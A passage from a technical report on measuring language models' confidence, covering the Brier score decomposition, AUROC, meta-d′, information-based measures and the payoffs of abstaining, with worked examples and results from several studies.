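$$\mathrm{BS} = \text{calibration} - \text{resolution} + b(1-b) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k\sum_{i \in k}(c_i - \bar{c}_k)^2 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_k\sum_{i \in k}(y_i - a_k)(c_i - \bar{c}_k).$$

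The first new term is the variance of the confidences within bins. The second is twice their covariance with the outcomes, which is positive when right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong answers in the same bin. For the overconfident predictor the two terms are 0.0003 and 0.0168, and the sum comes out right:

$$0.0773 - 0 + 0.21 + 0.0003 - 0.0168 = 0.2708.$$

Stephenson and colleagues recommend including both terms in a "generalised resolution", which depends less on bin width. In their example of 4,928 forecasts of Pacific sea surface temperature, the Brier score was 0.19, but the traditional terms added up to about 0.25 when all the forecasts were put in a single bin.

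Generalised resolution makes the terms add up to the Brier score again, but it doesn't recover the resolution lost by binning. For the overconfident predictor, it is only 0.0165, compared with a true resolution of 0.21. Generalised resolution exceeds traditional resolution by the amount the Brier score would worsen if we replaced every confidence with the mean of its bin. Here the traditional resolution is 0, and the generalised resolution is small because moving 0.99 and 0.95 to 0.978 makes little difference to the score. When a predictor uses only a few confidence levels, it is safer to group by the exact level.

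The mismatch also appears in measurements on language models. Xi and colleagues used ten bins of equal width, and for the confidence that Qwen3-14B stated on one set of questions, NQ-open, their three terms add up to 0.433, while the Brier score is 0.416. They attribute such gaps to the variance within bins, but variance alone would make the sum smaller than the Brier score, not larger. The covariance within bins must therefore outweigh the variance, which means that in some bins right answers had higher stated confidence, on average, than wrong ones.

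### The terms as differences between scores

Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, found a simpler way to read the identity, as a comparison of three forecasts for the same answers. The first is the confidence that the predictor issued. The second is a recalibrated version, which replaces each confidence level with the accuracy at that level. The third is the base rate for every answer. If we write their Brier scores as $B_{\text{issued}}$, $B_{\text{recal}}$ and $B_{\text{base}}$, then

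$$\begin{aligned}
\text{calibration term} &= B_{\text{issued}} - B_{\text{recal}},\\
\text{resolution} &= B_{\text{base}} - B_{\text{recal}},\\
\text{base-rate variance} &= B_{\text{base}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The calibration term is thus how much relabelling alone improves the score, and resolution is how much better the relabelled forecast scores than the base rate. The refinement score is the score after relabelling, $B_{\text{recal}}$. Relabelling the overconfident predictor turns 0.99 into 1 and 0.95 into 0, which lowers its score from 0.271 to 0. Relabelling changes nothing for the other two predictors.

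This relabelling uses the outcomes, so it can overstate a predictor's resolution when there are few answers at each level. If tiny random differences gave each of the constant predictor's answers its own level, the recalibrated forecast would be perfect, and the predictor would seem to have the maximum resolution of 0.21 even though its true resolution is zero. Very narrow bins can inflate resolution in the same way, while wide bins can hide some of it.

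Siegert's version allows other ways of recalibrating. For 27 yearly forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the last, recalibrating with five bins gave a calibration term of 0.022 and a resolution of 0.125. Fitting a smooth curve (logistic regression) gave 0.010 and 0.113. The forecasts and their Brier score of 0.139 were the same in both cases, so with this little data the choice of method alone could halve the calibration term.

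Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, remove much of this choice with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting recalibration in which the probability never falls as confidence rises. In effect, it starts with the exact confidence levels and merges neighbours whose accuracies are in the wrong order. For the overconfident predictor, it would keep 0.95 and 0.99 separate because accuracy rises from 0 to 1 between them. It would merge many of the spurious groups around 0.7.

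Siegert argues that the long-run average is often too easy to beat as a reference forecast, and that a better reference is the forecast we would use if the predictor were unavailable. For a language model, that might be its known success rate in each subject. Against that reference, the two-level predictor would have no resolution, because it adds no information to those known rates.

### What a high refinement score can mean

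A predictor may have a high refinement score because it ignores useful information or because there is none to be had. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separate the two. Let *q* be the probability of a right answer given all the information available, and *a* the accuracy at the confidence level the predictor assigned. Then

$$\text{refinement score} = E\bigl[(a - q)^2\bigr] + E\bigl[q(1-q)\bigr].$$

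The first part, the grouping loss, arises when a predictor gives the same confidence to answers with different chances of being right. The second part is the uncertainty that remains even with all the information.

If only the question's subject is known, *q* is 0.9 for geography and 0.5 for chemistry. The constant predictor's refinement score of 0.21 then consists of a grouping loss of 0.04 and an irreducible part of 0.17. The two-level predictor has no grouping loss, so no predictor could do better with the same information. But if the full question is known and the model always gives the same answer to it, every *q* is 0 or 1. The irreducible part is then zero, and the two-level predictor's entire 0.17 is grouping loss.

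Recalibration can't reduce the grouping loss, because it treats all answers with the same confidence alike. We also can't calculate the loss from confidences and outcomes alone, because we need an estimate of *q* from a source with more information, such as a more powerful predictor. So low resolution doesn't by itself show that a model has failed to use information it has.

### Other proper scoring rules

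The Brier score achieves what Brier wanted because it is proper. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes that the probability is *q* can never expect a better score by announcing something else. It is strictly proper if every other announcement has a worse expected score. If a forecaster believes *q* and announces *p*, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

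which is lowest at $p = q$. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome looks just as reasonable but isn't proper. With $q = 0.7$, its expected value is $0.7 - 0.4p$, so a forecaster who is 70% sure does best by claiming certainty.

DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, proved that every strictly proper score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part when there are two possible outcomes. Bröcker extended the three-part form to any finite number of outcomes. His version replaces the squared distance with a divergence $d(p,q)$, which is the expected penalty for announcing *p* when the probability is *q*, and the variance with an entropy $e(q)$, which is the expected score for announcing *q* itself:

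$$E[\text{score}] = e(b) - E\bigl[d(b, a)\bigr] + E\bigl[d(c, a)\bigr].$$

As before, *b* is the base rate, *c* the confidence and *a* the accuracy at that confidence. For the Brier score, $d(p,q) = (p-q)^2$ and $e(q) = q(1-q)$, which recovers Murphy's identity.

The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the constant predictor scores 0.611, the two-level predictor 0.509 and the overconfident predictor 0.906. The order is the same as before, and the overconfident predictor's resolution again cancels the base-rate term exactly.

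### Two virtues on one scale

Every strictly proper rule ranks some pairs of predictors the same way. DeGroot and Fienberg call one calibrated forecaster at least as refined as another if we could reproduce the second's forecasts from the first's, perhaps with some added randomness. Replacing both 0.9 and 0.5 with 0.7 turns the two-level predictor into the constant one, so the two-level predictor scores better under all of these rules. But Bröcker points out that this guarantee doesn't hold for miscalibrated forecasts, because one forecaster's better calibration can outweigh the other's better resolution.

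If the overconfident predictor gave the 30 wrong answers a confidence of 0.85 instead of 0.95, its Brier score would be 0.217, slightly worse than the constant predictor's 0.21, but its logarithmic score would be 0.576, better than the constant predictor's 0.611. The rankings differ because the two rules, though both strictly proper, penalize miscalibration differently.

The same trade-off arises in practice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three sources of confidence in small Qwen2.5 models, using 842 questions from tests of factual recall and mathematics. The sources were the confidence the model expressed in words, the agreement among ten sampled answers, and a linear probe trained to predict whether those samples would disagree.

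| Source of confidence | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Of the three sources of confidence, stated confidence has the best calibration but the worst Brier score. Ghosh and colleagues explain that, after calibration, it stayed close to the base rate, much like a forecaster who always predicts the average. Agreement between samples has nearly five times the calibration error of stated confidence but twice the resolution, and the gain in resolution is about five times as large as the increase in calibration error. The comparison covers only the 10 of 30 combinations of model and task for which all three sources were usable.

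Someone who needs one number to choose between predictors can reasonably use the Brier score. Foster and Hart go further and treat the refinement score as the part that shows expertise, since a forecaster can be calibrated without having any. But that is a claim about what expertise is, and it doesn't follow from the algebra. A predictor that gave 1 to the 70 right answers and 0.75 to the 30 wrong ones would have a Brier score of 0.169, almost the same as the two-level predictor's 0.17. This predictor can tell every right answer from every wrong one but is far too confident in its mistakes, while the two-level predictor has exactly the right confidence in each subject but can't distinguish between answers within it. Deciding which is closer to knowing what it knows requires a theory of knowledge or justification, and the philosopher Jeff Dunn has used this decomposition in developing one.

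## Discrimination: giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones

The Brier score mixes discrimination with calibration, so to compare predictors on discrimination alone, researchers mostly use the AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

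We can calculate AUROC by pairing every right answer with every wrong one. The example model's 70 right and 30 wrong answers make 2,100 pairs. The constant predictor gives both answers the same confidence in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, which random confidences would also average. The overconfident predictor gives the right answer 0.99 and the wrong one 0.95 in every pair, so its AUROC is 1. The two-level predictor gives the right answer more confidence in some pairs, the same in others and less in a few.

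| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Higher confidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | Chemistry | 45 × 25 = 1,125 | Right answer | 1,125 |
| Geography | Geography | 45 × 5 = 225 | Tie | 112.5 |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 25 × 25 = 625 | Tie | 312.5 |
| Chemistry | Geography | 25 × 5 = 125 | Wrong answer | 0 |

Its AUROC is therefore 1,550/2,100 = 0.738.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots the share of right answers we accept against the share of wrong ones as we vary the minimum confidence required. If we require a confidence of at least 0.9 from the two-level predictor, we accept 45 of the 70 right answers (64%) and 5 of the 30 wrong ones (17%). At a threshold of 0.5, we accept every answer. Joining the points (0, 0), (0.17, 0.64) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives the curve, and the area under it is again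 0.738.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Lowering the overconfident predictor's 0.95 to 0.05 would greatly improve its calibration but leave its AUROC at 1. The meteorologist Bob Glahn called this insensitivity to calibration a major deficiency of ROC curves. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2005), in *Comments on “Discussion of Verification Concepts in Forecast Verification”*, replied that it is also a major strength, just as a correlation coefficient is useful although it doesn't measure bias.

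### Resolution without discrimination

Jolliffe and Stephenson call this ability to tell outcomes apart "resolution", but Murphy's resolution term does not depend on which answers get the higher confidence. A predictor that gives 0.01 to each of the 70 right answers and 0.99 to each of the 30 wrong ones has the maximum resolution of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0, because every right answer gets lower confidence than every wrong one. CAWCR, an Australian weather research body, likewise says that a forecast system can have resolution even if its forecasts are wrong, whereas discrimination requires it to predict an outcome more often when that outcome occurs than when it does not. Anyone who knew the predictor worked backwards could use it to sort the answers perfectly, but it would be odd to say that such a model knows which of its answers are right.

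Confidence can also be informative when the AUROC is 0.5. If all 70 right answers get 0.5, 15 of the wrong answers get 0.4 and the other 15 get 0.6, the right answer has the higher confidence in exactly half the pairs of a right and a wrong answer, yet the resolution is again 0.21. *Resolution and discrimination* (Bröcker, 2014) argues that a forecast has no resolution exactly when it has no discrimination, but there "no discrimination" means that forecast and outcome are statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than an AUROC of 0.5.

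With a calibrated predictor, higher confidence always means higher accuracy, so these oddities can't arise. Draw two answers at random, with confidences *c* and *c′*. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is $c(1-c')$, the chance of the reverse is $c'(1-c)$, and the difference between the two is just $c - c'$. Working this through for a calibrated predictor with base rate *b* gives

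$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{E|c-c'|}{4b(1-b)}, \qquad \text{resolution} = \frac{E\bigl[(c-c')^2\bigr]}{2}.$$

For the two-level predictor, the confidences differ by 0.4 half of the time, which gives 0.738 and 0.04 as before.

Because resolution squares the differences, it gives a few large ones more weight than AUROC does, so the two measures can rank even calibrated predictors differently. For example, a predictor might give ten of the wrong answers 0 and the remaining 90 answers 0.778, their actual success rate. Its resolution is 0.054, compared with 0.04 for the two-level predictor, and its Brier score is also better. But its AUROC is lower, at 0.667, because the other 20 wrong answers tie with every right one.

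### AUROC depends on which questions are pooled

AUROC compares individual answers, but a predictor can score above 0.5 without any "per-case discrimination" within a subject. The two-level predictor gives every geography answer 0.9, so every pair ties and its AUROC on geography alone is 0.5. Its AUROC on chemistry alone is also 0.5, but it rises to 0.738 when we pool the two subjects.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that shows where the 0.738 comes from. Bulut applies it to repeated attempts at the same problem, but it works for any grouping:

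$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group. In the example, 850 of the 2,100 pairs come from one subject, so $\lambda$ is 0.405. The AUROC within subjects is 0.5. In the other 1,250 pairs the right answer wins 1,125 times, so the AUROC between subjects is 0.9. All of the predictor's advantage over chance therefore comes from comparing geography with chemistry.

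The same predictor can therefore have a different AUROC on a different set of questions. The two-level predictor's AUROC falls to 0.631 on the earlier mix of 20 geography and 80 chemistry questions, where it stays calibrated.

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, found a large effect of this kind in real models. Across seven open models, the AUROC of token probabilities was 0.82 on exam questions in English and 0.60 on translations into 16 African languages. But on the hardest tenth of the English questions, it was 0.54. Lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the gap between languages, since discarding right English answers at random until the accuracies matched didn't change it. The gap depended on which questions were kept. When Grimbly compared the languages within bands of equal English difficulty, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on how difficulty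 was scored and how the bands were weighted. Even within these bands, the translated questions were nearly always harder for the models, so it isn't clear how much of the gap is due to worse confidence estimates.

We can go further and pool only answers to one question. A predictor that uses only the question gives every attempt at it the same confidence, so its AUROC within the question is exactly 0.5, but its AUROC over many questions can still be high. Several studies report that probes can predict whether a model's reasoning will end in a right answer, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.95, sometimes from the first few tokens. Bulut took 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and scored each one by how often the model's *other* attempts at the same problem had succeeded. These scores had an AUROC of 0.873, although they were computed without the text of the solution or the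 problem.

Bulut also rebuilt one of these probes for a smaller model, using mathematics problems with 256 attempts each. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 when attempts at all problems were pooled, but 0.496, about chance, within single problems. The pooled figure was high because the probe had detected which problems were hard, not how a particular attempt was going. A second probe, trained to compare attempts at the same problem, found a weak signal about individual attempts, with an AUROC of 0.556 after 32 tokens.

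The signal is sometimes stronger. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four measures based on token probabilities in five models. In every model, each measure was better, on average across three benchmarks, at telling easy questions from hard ones than at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. On the second task, GPT-OSS-20B was near chance, while Gemma 4-E4B did comparatively well. Which task matters depends on how the confidences will be used. As *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out, confidences of 0.95 on every answer to an easy question and 0.05 on every answer to a hard one don't help choose between several answers to the same question.

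Pooling questions can also hide differences between subjects. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.712 on a broad set of exam questions, but 0.889 on applied and professional subjects and 0.485, about chance, on natural science. Individual models' patterns of stronger and weaker subjects mostly failed to reproduce when Cacioli split the questions in half, although Gemini's gap between these two subject groups was larger than sampling error would explain.

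Any claim of per-case discrimination should therefore specify the cases. A predictor may discriminate between subjects, between questions in one subject or between answers to one question, and success at one level doesn't imply success at the next. AUROC can't be computed for a single answer, because it needs at least one right answer and one wrong one. If a model always gives the same answer to a question, AUROC is undefined within that question, and the closest available test is to compare the question with very similar ones.

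### Type 1 and type 2 sensitivity

Psychologists have studied people's confidence with signal detection theory, which treats a decision as a judgement about noisy evidence. Take the task of deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. Every sentence produces some internal evidence, positive sentences tend to produce more of it, and the decider answers "positive" whenever it exceeds a threshold. If the evidence for both kinds of sentence follows normal distributions with the same spread, the distance between their means, in standard deviations, is

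$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences called positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences called positive. The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, $d'$ is about 2.

This is type 1 sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. Type 2 sensitivity, which this report calls discrimination, is the ability to tell one's own right answers from wrong ones by confidence. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, recommend separating it from bias, the general tendency to give high or low confidence. They regard AUROC as free of bias, but they reject computing a "type 2 $d'$" from confidence ratings, because confidence in right and wrong answers is not normally distributed with equal spread, even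 if the evidence about the sentences is. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) nevertheless uses a type 2 $d'$ for language models.

AUROC has a different problem: it tends to rise with task performance. Someone who answers two-choice questions by guessing gets about half of them right by luck, and introspection can't reveal which ones. But a person who finds most questions obvious will make mistakes mainly on the few unclear ones, and can easily doubt those answers.

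Better evidence can raise AUROC substantially, even for an observer that already uses its evidence perfectly. Suppose an ideal observer answers without bias and bases its confidence on how far the evidence lies from the threshold. With a $d'$ of 1, it gets 69% of answers right and its AUROC is 0.66. If better evidence raises $d'$ to 3, it gets 93% right and its AUROC rises to 0.90.

Meta-$d'$ corrects for this. It is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence and correctness. Dividing it by the actual $d'$ gives the M-ratio, a measure of efficiency. Fleming and Lau explain that at an M-ratio of 0.7, 30% of the evidence available for the decision is lost in judging confidence. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) notes that the ratio can exceed 1 if confidence draws on information that was not used to produce the answer.

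A model can have a high M-ratio even if its confidence often fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. The ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1 has an M-ratio of 1, but more than a third of the time it is more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one. AUROC is a better measure of how well confidence separates the two. When AUROC is low, the M-ratio helps show whether the model has poor evidence or makes poor use of it.

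The correction is also imperfect. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures and found that all have flaws and many still depend strongly on task performance.

### Meta-d′ in two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, argue for using meta-$d'$ with language models wherever possible. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks with two possible answers each. The models decided whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences on the first task and 10,000 on each of the others.

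| Task | Model | $d'$ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.874 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.805 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.852 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.726 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.629 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.668 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.772 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.565 |
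| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.546 |

All nine M-ratios are reliably below 1, so no model's confidence used all of its evidence. GPT-5's M-ratio hardly changes from task to task, while its AUROC ranges from 0.726 to 0.874, rising and falling with its $d'$. By AUROC alone, GPT-5 would seem much better at assessing its own answers on the first task than on the second. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second (0.805 against 0.668) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

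Servajean and Servajean picked that comparison to make their point, and it varies both the model and the task. When they compared different models on the same task, AUROC mostly led to the same conclusions as the M-ratio. AUROC also depends on the number of confidence levels. An ideal observer with DeepSeek's meta-$d'$ on the third task would reach an AUROC of about 0.64 on a continuous scale, well above the 0.565 they measured. The gap probably arises because the models used only part of the five-point scale outside the first task, which creates many ties.

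In a second experiment, the models were told that one of the two answers carried a high risk. This made GPT-5 less likely to give that answer on all three tasks, and it usually had the same effect on the other models. The threshold moved, but $d'$ changed clearly in only four of 27 comparisons. A model can thus become more cautious without getting better at telling the two kinds of sentence apart.

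For two-choice tasks like these, the M-ratio is a sound way to compare performances that differ in accuracy, as long as normal distributions with equal spread are a reasonable approximation. Most questions people ask language models are not two-choice questions.

### Why open questions need another measure

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, at first used the M-ratio for open trivia questions and later abandoned it. A question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" doesn't present one of two kinds of stimulus, and the model doesn't choose between two responses, so there is no type 1 $d'$ to divide by. One can still calculate a ratio by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus, but then $d'$ and meta-$d'$ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, which keeps their ratio near 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli found that the small remaining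 differences almost perfectly followed the shape of the confidence distributions.

*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) still cites the earlier trivia results as showing that M-ratios vary between subjects. Servajean and Servajean accept that one can relabel open answers this way, but warn that the assumptions behind meta-$d'$ may then fail.

Cacioli's replacement comes from Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*. It is the mutual information between correctness and confidence, divided by the entropy of correctness:

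$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}.$$

In other words, it is the share of our uncertainty about whether an answer is right that learning the confidence removes. It is 0 for the constant predictor, 0.167 for the two-level predictor and 1 for the overconfident one. It equals the resolution part of the logarithmic score divided by the base-rate entropy. Like resolution, it doesn't depend on whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence, so the predictor that works backwards would also get 1. Cacioli guarded against this by checking that accuracy rose with confidence in every model on both datasets.

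Although Cacioli calls this a measure of efficiency, it adjusts only for the base rate, not for how much evidence the model had. Dayan's other normalised measure is closer to the M-ratio. According to *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, it divides by the information expected from an observer with the same $d'$, but open questions have no $d'$.

Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven temperatures (settings for how randomly a model samples its words), for a total of 224,000 answers. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. The results below are for temperature 1.

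| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Normalised information, TriviaQA | Normalised information, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

AUROC and normalised information rank the models identically on each dataset, so the new measure changes no conclusion here. Even the best confidence signal removes less than a third of the uncertainty about which answers are right. Gemma-2's figures are close to those of the two-level predictor, which only recognises subjects and has an AUROC of 0.738 and normalised information of 0.167. Gemma-2 must be doing more than recognising subjects, because its confidence still carried information within each of six subjects, from 0.079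 in science and technology to 0.275 in popular culture. Science and technology was the weakest subject for all four models. The subjects are broad, though, so some of the information within them may just reflect differences in question difficulty.

Raising the temperature lowered all four models' accuracy but hardly changed how informative their confidence was, except for Llama-3-8B-Base, whose confidence became more informative. Mistral's confidence varied more among right answers than among wrong ones, and Llama-3-8B-Base showed the opposite pattern, a difference that neither ECE nor AUROC can reveal.

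The table comes from the third version of the study. In the second, the program that marked the answers looked for a close match with a list of accepted ones, and often rejected a right answer inside a longer sentence. When people checked 1,200 of its decisions, they found that it had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Based on this marking, the second version reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence, without exception. Mistral appeared to have the lowest accuracy, 42.7%, and the highest normalised information, 0.328.

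The third version also accepts an answer that contains a listed one. This raised Mistral's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and dropped it from first to third of the four models in how informative its confidence was. The rank correlation between accuracy and information weakened from −1 to −0.80 on TriviaQA, which is weak evidence with only four models, and went to zero on Natural Questions. Cacioli has withdrawn the claim. The marking is still imperfect. In a further check of 630 responses from seven models, 18.4% of the answers the new program rejected were right, and this share varied by a factor of 2.4 between models, so the order of the models could change again.

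## What calibration and discrimination each contribute to deciding whether to answer

The simplest decision that depends on confidence is whether a model should answer a question or say "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *c* points and abstaining earns 0. (Here *c* is a cost, not a confidence.) If the answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

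$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\,c = p(1+c) - c,$$

which is more than 0 exactly when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point and declining to answer scores 0. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. If a wrong answer loses nothing, the threshold is 0 and even a wild guess is worth making.

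### What the three predictors earn

The table shows what each example predictor earns on its 100 questions if we use its confidence as *p*. The last two columns show what it earns after we recalibrate each confidence level to match the accuracy at that level.

| Predictor | *c* = 2 (threshold 2/3) | *c* = 4 (threshold 0.8) | *c* = 2, recalibrated | *c* = 4, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
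| Two-level | 35 | 25 | 35 | 25 |
| Overconfident | 10 | −50 | 70 | 70 |

The constant predictor can only answer everything or nothing. With a penalty of 2 points per wrong answer, it answers everything and scores 70 − 60 = 10, and with a penalty of 4 it answers nothing. The two-level predictor answers only the geography questions, scoring 45 − 10 = 35 with a penalty of 2 and 45 − 20 = 25 with a penalty of 4. The overconfident predictor answers everything at both penalties, because it assigns even its wrong answers a confidence of 0.95, and it loses 50 points when the penalty is 4. After recalibration, it answers only the 70 questions it gets right.

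So discrimination limits how many points we can get by using a predictor, and calibration lets us reach that limit with a threshold calculated from the payoffs alone. Recalibrating the constant predictor gains nothing, because its predictions give no information about which answers to withhold. We could also get the 70 points without calibration if we had a record of the overconfident predictor's past answers. The record would show that every answer at 0.99 was right and every answer at 0.95 was wrong, so we could set the threshold between them.

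Miscalibration does harm only when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the threshold. When a wrong answer loses 50 points, the threshold is 0.98, and the overconfident predictor scores the full 70 points without correction, while the two-level predictor abstains on everything. Similarly, discrimination helps only if it puts answers on different sides of the threshold. When a wrong answer loses 0.5 points, the two-level and constant predictors both answer everything and score 55 points each.

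The Brier score averages over all these cases. If we divide every payoff by $1+c$ and write *t* for the threshold, a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one costs *t*. Compared with someone who knows which answers are right, a predictor loses *t* by giving a wrong answer and $1-t$ by withholding a right one. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the loss on an answer with confidence *p* is

$$\int_0^p t\,dt = \frac{p^2}{2} \ \text{ if it is wrong,} \qquad \int_p^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} \ \text{ if it is right.}$$

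This is half the squared error, so the Brier score is twice the average loss when all thresholds are equally likely. But someone who faces a single known penalty may do better with the predictor that has the worse Brier score, as happens when the penalty is 50.

### Selective accuracy

Selective accuracy is the accuracy on the questions a model chooses to answer, and coverage is the share it answers. With selective accuracy *A* and threshold *t*, the average payoff per question is

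$$\text{coverage} \times (1+c) \times (A - t).$$

For the two-level predictor with a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer, this is 0.5 × 5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.25, or 25 points per 100 questions. Selective accuracy is hard to interpret without coverage, since a model can reach 100% by answering one easy question and abstaining on the rest.

Lowering the required confidence raises coverage. The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among the answered questions against coverage, and it depends only on the order of the confidences. The two-level predictor has 90% selective accuracy at 50% coverage, and the overconfident predictor has 100% at 70% coverage. The constant predictor can reach partial coverage only by choosing questions at random, so its expected selective accuracy is 70% at any coverage.

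Grimbly used this curve to show how weak discrimination limits the share of questions models can answer in African languages. The models could abstain on the questions they were least confident about, but had to keep their error rate no higher than in English. They could answer only 7.6% of translated exam questions, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have let them answer far more. Recalibrating the confidences without changing their order improved calibration but didn't increase the share they could answer.

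### Stating the threshold in the question

Most tests of language models set the penalty for an error to 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that models keep guessing partly because developers optimise them for such tests. They propose stating a threshold *t* in each question and telling the model that a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. This is the threshold rule solved for the penalty, so thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9.

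Stating the threshold matters because the penalty for wrong answers determines whether a model should be cautious or bold, and a model that doesn't know the penalty can't choose between the two. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and otherwise abstains. We can check this without asking for a probability, by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. But like ordinary calibration, behavioural calibration doesn't require a model to know which of its answers are right. A model that used the constant predictor would be behaviourally calibrated if it answered every question when the threshold was below 0.7 and none when it was above. We could detect this from its low score at high thresholds.

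In a follow-up experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA. They tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Ordinary grading made the safeguard look harmful, because it lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%. When the stated penalty for a wrong answer was 1, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30, and it improved all four models' average scores at every penalty.

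The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a firm that compares models, reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}.$$

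This rate is meant to show how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know. In autumn 2026 it varied widely among leading models. The lowest rate was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4 (Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort). Artificial Analysis (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 51% in September, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum effort.

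A low rate may mean that a model recognises which of its answers are wrong, or only that it rarely answers. A model that never answers has a rate of 0%. The two-level predictor has a rate of 100% if it answers everything. If it answers only geography, it gives 5 wrong answers and leaves 50 questions unattempted, for a rate of 9%. If we instead withheld 50 answers at random, we would expect 15 wrong answers and a rate of 23%. The drop from 100% to 23% therefore comes from answering less, and the further drop to 9% comes from discrimination.

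Kalai and colleagues' results for two smaller OpenAI models show how much willingness to answer can matter. They asked each model the SimpleQA questions once without further instructions and once with an instruction to guess when unsure. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

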